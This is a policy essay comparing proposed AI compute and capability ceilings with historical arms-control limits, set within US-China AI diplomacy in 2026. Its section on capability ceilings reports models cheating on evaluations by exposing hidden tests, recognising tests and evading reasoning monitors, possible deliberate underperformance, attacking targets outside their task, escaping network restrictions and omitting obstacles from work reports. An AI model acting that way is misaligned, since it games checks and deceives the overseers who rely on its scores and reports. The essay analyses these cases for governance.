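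The boundary would also be difficult to draw. A technique that helps a medical model learn from fewer scans might help a language model learn from less text. In the United States, the ban might conflict with the right to free speech. The closest precedent is a 1946 law that makes certain nuclear information secret even when a private citizen discovers it. In 1979 the government tried to use it to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

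Critics could also object that tracking researchers and controlling every large computer would help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues admit the risk but think the present course is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might give one to ten people unmatched power. That answer will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is likely soon, because others would see the treaty as imposing surveillance now to prevent a danger that might never arrive.

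### Lowering the number

Both drafts allow the ceiling to change. Miotti expected the thresholds to fall as algorithms improved and wanted a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review them. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would test models from permitted runs to see how much capability a given amount of compute now produced. In an emergency its director could lower the ceiling at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

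Scher and colleagues say that requiring the United States and China to agree on changes protects the treaty from short-term pressure to relax it. The requirement stops either government from raising the ceiling alone, but it also lets either one refuse to lower it. Leaving this kind of ceiling unchanged loosens the rule every year, so a government that wanted more powerful AI would only have to block each reduction. The naval treaties needed agreement to raise their limits, so a deadlock kept them strict. An AI treaty could get the same effect from a ceiling that fell automatically every year unless both governments agreed to stop it, but neither draft includes one.

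A falling ceiling would also need a falling limit on unregistered chips. Sixteen H100s take two years to perform 10^24 operations. If efficiency triples every year, three years later 0.6 of an H100 could produce an equally capable model in the same time. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, 0.07 of an H100 would be enough. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer machines, so 0.07 of one is less than an ordinary home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

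## Capping what an AI system can do instead of the compute behind it

A ceiling on training compute allows more capable models every year as methods improve, and it does not restrict the capabilities a model gains after training. A capability ceiling would avoid both problems because it limits measured performance.

A ceiling on capability resembles the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests more than the naval limits on tonnage. Naval architects could calculate a battleship's displacement from its drawings, years before it sailed. Nobody can work out a model's abilities that way, so it has to be tested on tasks, much as evidence of a bomb's yield came from setting it off. But an explosion's yield is the same however well it is measured, while a model's score depends on what the tester asks, what tools the model has and how hard the tester tries.

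### What the rule would have to specify

If two governments agreed to prohibit any model that solves more than half of a set of hacking problems, they would have to settle at least five things.

1. The tasks. A model may have seen published problems and their answers during training. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company worried about this kind of contamination and built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Governments would have to keep replacing problems too, and a harder or easier set would move the ceiling.

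2. The score. They could count the share of problems solved, the cost of solving them or the length of the tasks a model can finish. They would also need a rule for a model that gets the right answer by cheating.

3. The tools. A model that can run code, search the internet or keep notes usually does better than the same model without them.

4. The effort. Testers can draw more out of a model by rewriting prompts, allowing many attempts or giving it some extra training, which they call elicitation. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions an early rule that set this effort at 1 per cent of compute. If that means training compute, the figure for a 10^26 FLOP model is 10^24, as much as MIRI's draft treaty would allow for a whole training run. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the figure with a general requirement to match the effort expected of potential attackers,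 which is a better aim but one that two governments could interpret very differently.

5. The tester. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. METR reports that their review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on such an arrangement as formal oversight.

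### GPT-5.6 Sol under an 11-hour and a 24-hour ceiling

METR's main measure looks well suited to a ceiling because it gives a single number in hours. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. It then calculates the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time.

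Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark it. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways, and a ceiling would have had different effects under each:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% range | 11-hour ceiling | 24-hour ceiling |
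|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | Over by 18 minutes | Under |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | Over | Over |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over | Over |

An 11-hour ceiling would have prohibited Sol under all three methods. But under the usual rule, Sol would have exceeded the ceiling by far less than the uncertainty in the estimate, and an understanding on slight breaches like the one in the 1974 test treaty would probably have excused it. With a 24-hour ceiling, whether Sol was legal would have depended on the method. That ceiling would also have been at or beyond the length of METR's longest tasks, where the estimate relies on extending a curve.

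Under the usual rule, any ceiling between 5 and 40 hours would have been open to dispute. The top of that range is eight times the bottom, compared with four times for foreign seismic estimates of a 150-kiloton explosion. METR's range for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was 75 to 350 minutes, so the top was less than five times the bottom.

If a ceiling counted cheating as failure, a model that cheated more would appear less capable and be more likely to stay under the legal limit. Counting cheating as success would overstate a model's skill at ordinary programming, although regulators would want to know whether it can break into a hidden test.

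METR did not consider any of its three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's highest danger level for AI self-improvement, based on other scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement may well be right, but it would be a weak basis for a prohibition, because the developer supplied part of the evidence and extrapolating the trend would miss a model that departs from it.

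### One model, two scores

In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

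| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Under a 50 per cent ceiling, Astra with the Standard harness would have been legal at medium effort and illegal at high effort. With the Provider Adapter harness it would have been illegal at every setting. Fixing the effort level would not have been enough, because the harness also changed the score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in OpenAI's adapter beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. The 99.9 per cent run also cost less than the 62.7 per cent one, at about $18,800 against $26,100.

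OpenAI had already found something similar with Sol. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness.

ARC Prize now publishes both results. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, while the Provider Adapter is closer to what a customer can get. A ceiling meant to limit danger should use the strongest setup available, because a hostile user would. But testers would then depend on the developer to hand over its best setup, and a developer close to the ceiling would have good reason to withhold it.

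### Full marks, and models that recognise a test

Astra achieved a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 within about six months of the test's release in March 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also claims 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Such tests can still show that a model has passed a 50 per cent limit. But they work poorly when governments want to permit today's models and stop stronger ones, because two models with full marks may differ greatly in ability. Governments would then have to agree on a new test, which would mean negotiating the ceiling again.

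Models also increasingly recognise tests. METR noticed Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading systems that monitor a model's written reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes these findings and wonders whether a slight fall in the model's scores on some biological tests was deliberate. He offers no evidence that it was, but outsiders could not easily rule it out, a difficulty that seismologists did not face when measuring nuclear explosions.

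The same doubt applies to reassuring results about a model's conduct. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built traps to see whether a model would attack targets outside its task. *Path to Astra* reports that Sol did so in 56 per cent of trials, while the launch announcement, which may describe a different version of the test, gives 48 per cent. Astra never did, but a model that recognised the traps would also have scored zero.

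### OpenAI's thresholds

AI companies' own thresholds are the nearest thing to capability ceilings in practice, although they only trigger extra precautions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A High model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and a Critical model could open unprecedented new ones, as quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the safeguards, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

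A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish when a person gives it only a general goal.

Neither condition includes a number, and OpenAI decides how many systems count as "many". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, called the High level for cybersecurity vague and the Critical level extremely high. It also found the required amount of assurance unclear.

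A model reached that extremely high level within a year and a half. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It slowed development until safeguards were ready, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That run restarted on 28 August.

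On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model. Experts had watched it break out of a well-protected browser and take full control of an operating system, which was better evidence than its saturated test score. In the same announcement OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release, and it began releasing the model two days later. Only a small group of testers initially got the advanced cyber functions. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.

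The Critical label therefore brought a few weeks' delay and restricted access. Riley reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that by November OpenAI was offering GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for authorised research into software flaws. A capability ceiling with the same definition would have prohibited every version of Astra.

OpenAI did withhold one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved in late September. It said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The decision was about the model's conduct and was not a limit on its ability. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November and was the first model OpenAI had released at the High level for self-improvement. It was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave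 out known obstacles when reporting its work, so one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 may remain.

### Anthropic's policy and its competitors

Under earlier versions of Anthropic's policy, the company would have stopped training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, bases its commitments on what competitors are doing:

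| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can |
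| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic's promise to delay while in the lead works somewhat like the escalator clauses in the London naval treaties, because a rival's progress releases the party from its restraint. But a government that used Article 21 had to tell its partners how many extra tons it wanted, and its other limits stayed in force. Anthropic's commitment would end completely once the company believed it had lost its lead, and it need not notify rivals first. If comparisons with competitors play a major part in a decision to proceed, the policy requires approval from both the board and an independent trust that helps govern the company, and Anthropic must discuss those comparisons in a public risk report.

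OpenAI has a looser escape term. It announced in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system.

Anthropic's promise to delay applies only to "highly capable" models, those that pass its threshold for automated research. A model passes if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a main cause. In Anthropic's example of the second test, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling that speed fits two years' progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

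Anthropic reworded this threshold in April and again in July. The July version excludes the case in which AI makes up for a slowdown in other sources of progress, leaving the overall gain at ninefold. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Governments would find it at least as hard to write such a threshold into a treaty.

Anthropic defends the new policy as a response to a collective action problem, arguing that developers with weaker protections would set the pace if it paused alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports a further argument, that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold because the consequences were so burdensome. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone involved in the early work on such policies, says that a large voluntary pause was never a core goal. In *Anthropic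 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

The competitive argument favors a rule that binds every developer, so it supports a treaty. But the problem of incentives would remain, because a strict ceiling would give a developer even more reason to test its systems gently than Anthropic's old pledge did. A government that wanted its own companies to win might not object.

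### The model exists before anyone can measure it

A nuclear test destroys the bomb, but an AI model is a file of parameters that can still be used or copied after a test. If testers find that a model exceeds the ceiling, the developer could keep the file and use it internally, or someone could steal it. A government could order the developer to delete the file, but inspectors could not be sure that they had found every copy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI added protection and encryption for Astra's parameters during development. These measures make theft harder but do not stop a developer from keeping its own model.

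Testing can itself be dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in involved an unreleased OpenAI model. While being tested on the new version of ExploitBench, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

Testers could leave a safety margin. Anthropic's early rules included a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of the methods. Tests were meant to trigger a warning while a model was still that far from a dangerous level. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a sixfold buffer gives almost ten months' warning. If it grows 81-fold, the same buffer gives less than five months, so a fixed buffer gives the least warning when progress is fastest. Anthropic dropped the number in 2024 because the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about the right margin.

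A regulator could also test the model partway through training. A 90-day run on a constant number of chips uses a sixth of its compute by day 15, and testers could then examine a saved copy before allowing the run to continue. The copy would not have gone through post-training, so it would appear weaker than the finished model. Testers would have to do some post-training themselves or accept a large uncertainty. A developer can also improve a finished model later, sometimes without a major new training run, as OpenAI noted in 2025.

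OpenAI has moved towards checks during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, as a distant aim. By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from training to internal use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It was also training frontier models without live internet access.

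These checks have sometimes stopped work. After a model in training got past network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Under a treaty, inspectors would need the power to give that order. They would also need far more access than outside testers have now. METR thinks nobody without deep access to a developer's internal systems can confirm that models are not simply learning to evade monitoring.

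### Agreeing on what no system may do

A list of prohibited capabilities would avoid the need for numerical scores. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. The American and British bills against superintelligence take a similar approach.

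Such a list gives developers no figure to build up to, but somebody still has to use the same imperfect tests to decide when a model has a prohibited capability. The parties would also have to agree on what belongs on the list. OpenAI's first framework included a Critical level for persuasion, which covered models able to convince almost anyone to act against their beliefs. The company removed the category in 2025, arguing that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument unconvincing. A treaty would at least stop one company from shortening the list on its own.

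Governments would find it easiest to prohibit abilities that no model yet has. A ban on OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity would not have required the company to give up anything in April 2025, but in September 2026 it would have forced OpenAI to give up its best model two days before the release.

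## Whether AI ceilings could follow the arms control pattern

The table compares the three arms limits and the two kinds of AI ceiling on the same five questions. No AI ceiling is in force, so the compute column follows MIRI's draft treaty and the capability column reflects how companies and outside testers measure models now.

| | Warship tonnage | Test yield | Missile range and payload | Training compute | Measured capability |
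|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the number stand for? | Strength of a fleet | Power of new warheads | Ability to deliver a crude nuclear warhead | How capable a model will be | What a model could do in the wrong hands |
| How do the parties define it? | Weight without fuel or reserve feed water | 150 kilotons per explosion | 500 kg over 300 km, allowing for lighter loads | Operations that change a model's parameters | No agreed tasks, tools or effort |
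| Who measures it? | Each navy declared its own ships | Foreign seismologists, later also inspectors | Each exporting government | Inspectors who track chips and training runs | Mostly the developer |
| What do designers do just under it? | Build large cruisers, understate draught | Test at reduced yield and calculate the rest | Sell missiles with a 280 km range | Learn from older models, spend more compute on each answer | Test gently, hold back the best setup |
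| How does it change or end? | New treaties, escalator clauses, Japan's notice | Both countries stopped testing | Consensus, or one member's reinterpretation | It would have to fall every year | New tests once models get full marks |

Anyone who expects an AI ceiling to work as the arms limits did has to accept five premises:

1. The number tracks what the parties care about.
2. Each party can check the others without exposing too many secrets.
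3. The definition withstands designers who want to get round it.
4. The parties can revise the number faster than it loses its meaning.
5. The parties prefer a capped world to a race.

A cap can work without inspections. The Washington Naval Treaty had none, but it still held down the number of battleships until 1936.

### Whether the number tracks what matters

In *AI Dialogue with China*, published shortly before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, the Washington think tank R Street Institute argues that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage" because nobody can count a model's parameters in a way that corresponds to its ability. But the main proposals count training operations, not parameters, and Zhang and colleagues found that top scores rise steadily with training compute. Tonnage was no better a guide to the ability of individual ships, as Britain's Malaya and Renown showed.

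The two measures differ more in how well they hold up over time. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, three years of better methods let a given amount of compute do work that once took about 216 times as much. Naval architects never got a comparable improvement from a ton of steel. R Street's objection is therefore weak when a compute ceiling starts, but it becomes stronger every year that the parties leave the ceiling unchanged.

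Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, object to the whole approach. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap, because it is a general-purpose technology. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning, a phishing campaign at noon and help to design proteins in the evening, and an inspector would see no difference. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument, from a conversation with one of them.)

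The example counts heavily against any rule about how people use AI. It also counts against a capability ceiling, because someone has to choose which of the model's many abilities to test. It counts less against a compute ceiling, because an inspector can measure the size of a training run without asking what the model is for.

Arms control treaties have often covered more than the weapons governments feared most, because broader limits were easier to verify. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that governments mainly feared nuclear-armed missiles, but several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missiles because missiles were easier to observe than their warheads. They suggest the same approach for small drones that attack people, since a ban on all armed small drones would be easier to verify than a ban on only those with advanced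 software.

### Checking without giving away secrets

R Street's strongest historical warning is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed and then secretly violated by building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street thinks lawful and unlawful AI research programmes would be just as hard to tell apart. But the convention had no inspectors, so it is mainly evidence about treaties without verification, whereas MIRI's draft would put American and Chinese inspectors on site.

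Lamberth and Scharre, who write about military AI, argue that inspections work less well for software than for missiles, because a government can change a program as soon as the inspectors leave, far faster than it could build another missile. Devices that monitor the software continuously might solve this, but a routine update just before a conflict could then set off an alarm and look like a violation.

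A ceiling on training avoids much of this problem, because a large run needs thousands of chips working together for days or weeks. In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues give this as their main answer to sceptics. A handful of companies make the chips and the machines used to produce them, and a large cluster draws enough power for outsiders to notice.

Dodge and Hochberg disagree. They list chip-hours, model files, engineers and electricity as the things states compete over, and write that "none of these are amenable to inspections or ceilings". Yet they want the United States and its allies to deny chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and they cite estimates that the Western advantage will last five to ten years. Governments cannot enforce such controls without knowing fairly well where the chips go.

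Evidence from export controls suggests that governments often do not know where restricted chips end up. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents found at least 11 organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Leaks like these would hurt a ceiling more than an export ban. A ban still succeeds if it slows China, even if a few thousand chips get through, whereas one hidden building with that many chips could break a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. However, a treaty would place inspectors inside China, which an export ban does not.

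Counting chips will also become harder if China makes more of its own. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on the small number of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip that Chinese buyers can license. He said China was trying to build its own chips and was probably many years behind. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories to count Chinese-made chips, because the records of Nvidia and its Taiwanese manufacturer would not cover them.

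Dodge and Hochberg expect an unequal result even if both countries sign. They argue that American courts would enforce the treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese developers ignored it. This is a good reason not to rely on declarations, but a weaker objection to physical inspection. Foreign inspectors could count the chips in a building without a Chinese court's help, though the government would have to let them in.

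They also say the Soviet Union had an extremely poor record of compliance. The 150-kiloton limit is a partial counterexample, since later evidence mostly supports Soviet compliance. Their point about enforcement is harder to answer. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Versailles treaty and did nothing effective to stop it. Similarly, British officials noticed that the Italian cruiser Gorizia was overweight when it was at Gibraltar, but never protested.

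### How the definition fares against designers

Before the First World War, governments had banned poison gas only in projectiles, so Germany technically complied when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. Lamberth and Scharre use the case to show how badly drafters can predict a technology. They find that states at war have generally complied with complete bans more reliably than with rules that allow some uses. Complicated rules have worked too, notably in the American and Soviet nuclear treaties, but those involved two countries and restricted building in peacetime. A ceiling agreed between the United States and China could share both advantages, although other countries would have to join fairly soon.

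Costlow argues from the 1922 Washington treaty that a limit moves competition elsewhere. But the treaty restrained navies even where they worked around it, because a heavy cruiser was a poor substitute for a battleship. Aircraft carriers were the major exception.

A developer under a compute ceiling could train a smaller model on the output of a larger one, or spend more compute on each answer. Either would produce a more capable AI system, which the ceiling is meant to prevent. An AI developer would give up less by evading a limit than a naval designer did, so the premise about definitions is weaker for compute than it was for tonnage.

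An agreement can avoid this problem by prohibiting a purpose instead of setting a number. A 1995 protocol, for example, prohibits the use of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, without limiting the power of lasers. Lamberth and Scharre count it as a success so far. This approach suits a weapon with one obvious function, but a company that trains a general-purpose model can truthfully say that it did not design the model for cyberattacks, even if the model is very good at them.

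### Revising the number in time

Members of the missile regime took about 14 months, from November 1991 to January 1993, to extend their rules to chemical and biological weapons. If algorithmic efficiency rises three- to sixfold a year, the effective compute allowed under a fixed ceiling would grow by a factor of about 3.6 to 8 in that time.

Diplomats can change a limit quickly. In 1938 the United States, Britain and France agreed on a new battleship limit after three months of formal talks, and a compute ceiling would loosen by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6 in that time. But those governments were raising a limit, while an AI treaty would require governments to lower one repeatedly. The 1936 London treaty cut the maximum size of a cruiser from 10,000 to 8,000 tons, but none of the arms agreements had a limit that fell every year.

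An outdated rule may also collapse. Maritime law once required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant crew aboard before sinking the ship. Lamberth and Scharre recount that Germany initially tried to comply in the First World War, but even lightly armed merchant ships could attack its surfaced submarines, and the restraint failed.

### Whether the parties prefer a capped world

Lamberth and Scharre argue that governments weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising it seems. States have largely given up chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which are far worse, because nuclear weapons are so useful politically. Many armed forces expect AI to be decisive, and Lamberth and Scharre think this belief could prevent restraint even if it is exaggerated.

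The Washington treaty is an exception, because it capped the most prized weapon of its day. Costlow attributes this to American industrial capacity. Japan and Britain feared that they would lose a naval race and be stuck in an inferior position. President Warren Harding planned to try friendly persuasion first and, if the other naval powers refused a deal, to win the race. The United States, as the strongest builder, therefore offered the cap, and the others accepted it as the least bad choice.

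Dodge and Hochberg put China in roughly the position that Japan held then. They argue that China is behind in both chips and leading models and would gain by slowing everyone down, so the United States should refuse a ceiling. But the United States was also ahead in industrial capacity in 1921, and it proposed the limit anyway. The difference is that Congress was paying for battleships and had tired of buying them, while private investors pay for much of the AI race, including Stargate, the $500 billion data centre project that President Trump announced in January 2025. Dodge and Hochberg note that actual spending on Stargate has lagged well behind what was announced.

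AI might also escape governments' control, which gives them a reason to restrain it that they lacked with battleships. Lamberth and Scharre mention that popes banned the crossbow, and rulers regulated early firearms, when these weapons threatened their hold on power. A superintelligence that nobody could control would threaten the leaders of both countries. But this would motivate only leaders who believe the risk is real. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that Trump told Nvidia's chief executive in September that the idea of AI taking over was a "hoax".

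### Larger breaches that spread by copying

Naval Gazing estimated that a navy could hide about 30 per cent extra weight by misreporting draught. An AI developer could hide much more. A thousand H100 chips running for a year at the speed assumed in MIRI's draft would perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 31 times the draft's ceiling. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether intelligence services would find such a cluster.

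On the scale of Ho and colleagues, the return on compute is 0.168 and recent gains are about 0.55 a year, which gives a rough idea of how much a party would gain by breaching a ceiling.

| Breach | Gain in capability | Equivalent in recent progress |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent over, about the same as Bismarck | 0.168 × ln 1.2 = 0.03 | About 3 weeks |
| 31 times over | 0.168 × ln 31 = 0.58 | About a year |

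Small violations would therefore matter little, and inspectors could tolerate a wide margin of error, but they would still need to detect large secret training runs. These figures are only indicative, especially in the top row, which applies the estimate to a very small change in compute.

A battleship built in breach of a treaty added one ship to a fleet, and rival states could eventually see it. The owner of an AI model could train it in secret and then, because it is a file, run thousands of copies in data centres that inspectors had approved for ordinary use. Scrapping a battleship also left no copy behind, whereas copies of a deleted model could remain.

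A lead in AI might also last, because if AI systems speed up AI research, the side that broke the ceiling first might improve too quickly for its rivals to catch up. When Japan built Yamato, by contrast, other navies could respond with large ships of their own within several years. The Nixon and Ford administrations could accept doubtful yield estimates because one concealed test mattered little, but a government that expected one concealed training run to decide the competition could not accept as much uncertainty.

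Nobody knows whether AI research will speed up that much. If it does not, a breach would bring only a temporary advantage, and the other side could respond in kind. Lamberth and Scharre think the fear of a matching response does more than a treaty's legal status to make states comply. They cite a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 in which one side's violations almost always led to violations by the other.

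The threat to respond in kind to a violation would be very credible in AI, since the chips would already be installed. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI ceiling, in about 12 days. This might deter cheating, but the whole agreement could also collapse within weeks of a suspected violation, even if the suspicion were false.

### Whether a cap ends in a surge of building

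The Washington treaty's limits bound Japan until the end of 1936, and Japan's notice of withdrawal released all five powers at once. The United States, Britain and France then made a treaty that limited only the size of ships, and they soon raised its battleship limit. R Street's claim that the Washington treaty favoured the party that left it, because Japan built freely after 1934 while the others remained constrained, is therefore only partly right.

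Costlow makes a better argument, drawing on the historian John Maurer, that the treaty created an expectation of further treaties. Congress was reluctant to pay for ships that might be scrapped under the next agreement, and the Admiralty thought it unwise to ask for more carriers while politicians were discussing reductions. The United States sometimes did not build up to its limits, and between 1921 and 1938 its naval construction did not keep pace with Japan's.

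The American surge gave Japan a reason to hurry. A Japanese government document of September 1941 predicted that American naval power would overtake Japan's after the next autumn, and Japan would then have to surrender without a fight. Costlow does not say that arms control directly caused the war, and slow funding in the 1930s probably mattered more than the legal limits.

The nuclear test limit did not end in a surge, since both countries stopped testing in the early 1990s. Whether an AI pause would end like the naval one depends largely on what happens to the chips. British shipyards shrank during the battleship holiday, which slowed later rearmament. Chips would remain useful under a ceiling on training because companies would still need them to run existing models. MIRI's draft would register chips but let members keep buying them.

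Suppose governments freeze the largest training run at its present size for three years, while companies buy enough chips to have made runs 4.5 times larger every year. When the freeze ends, they can immediately start a run 4.5³, or about 91, times as large. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, capability would develop as follows:

| Time | Gain without a freeze | Gain with a freeze |
|---|---|---|
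| After 1 year | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| After 2 years | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| After 3 years | 1.65 | 0.90 |
| After the first large run that follows | About 1.65 | About 1.65 |

Better methods produce the gains during the freeze, and the large run then adds about 0.75 at once, which is well over a year of progress at the recent pace. The freeze would have kept the leading models less capable for three years, but a sudden jump would have followed. The jump might be smaller in practice, because developers would have little recent experience with large runs and might have bought fewer chips.

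Governments could reduce the jump by also limiting chip production or by raising the ceiling in steps. Both remedies require continued cooperation, so they would not help if the treaty ended because one government withdrew, as Japan did.

### The American and Chinese position in December 2026

The United States and China were discussing AI risks by December 2026, but neither government supported slowing development. Trump and Xi Jinping had met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September. The main AI result of the Washington meeting was an agreement to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

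The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent described the plans in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

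This is close to R Street's recommendation in May of continuous talks, a crisis channel like the Cold War hotline and no binding commitments. R Street objected to a finance minister leading the American side, and noted that China had sent diplomats without technical expertise to earlier talks under President Biden. The two sides would need engineers to compare test methods, and they would have to agree on tests before a capability ceiling could begin.

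The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Bessent later told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it.

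Such an understanding lacks both clarity and verification by Lamberth and Scharre's standards. They also give examples of informal restraint that held, such as American and Soviet caution in deploying anti-satellite weapons, and observe that arms agreements often build on earlier ones. The Shenzhen understanding could be a first step toward later agreements, but it restricts how armed forces use AI and does not limit how capable the systems may become.

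At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he also said it needed watching. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's position, but the two leaders were closer on the pace of development than that suggests.

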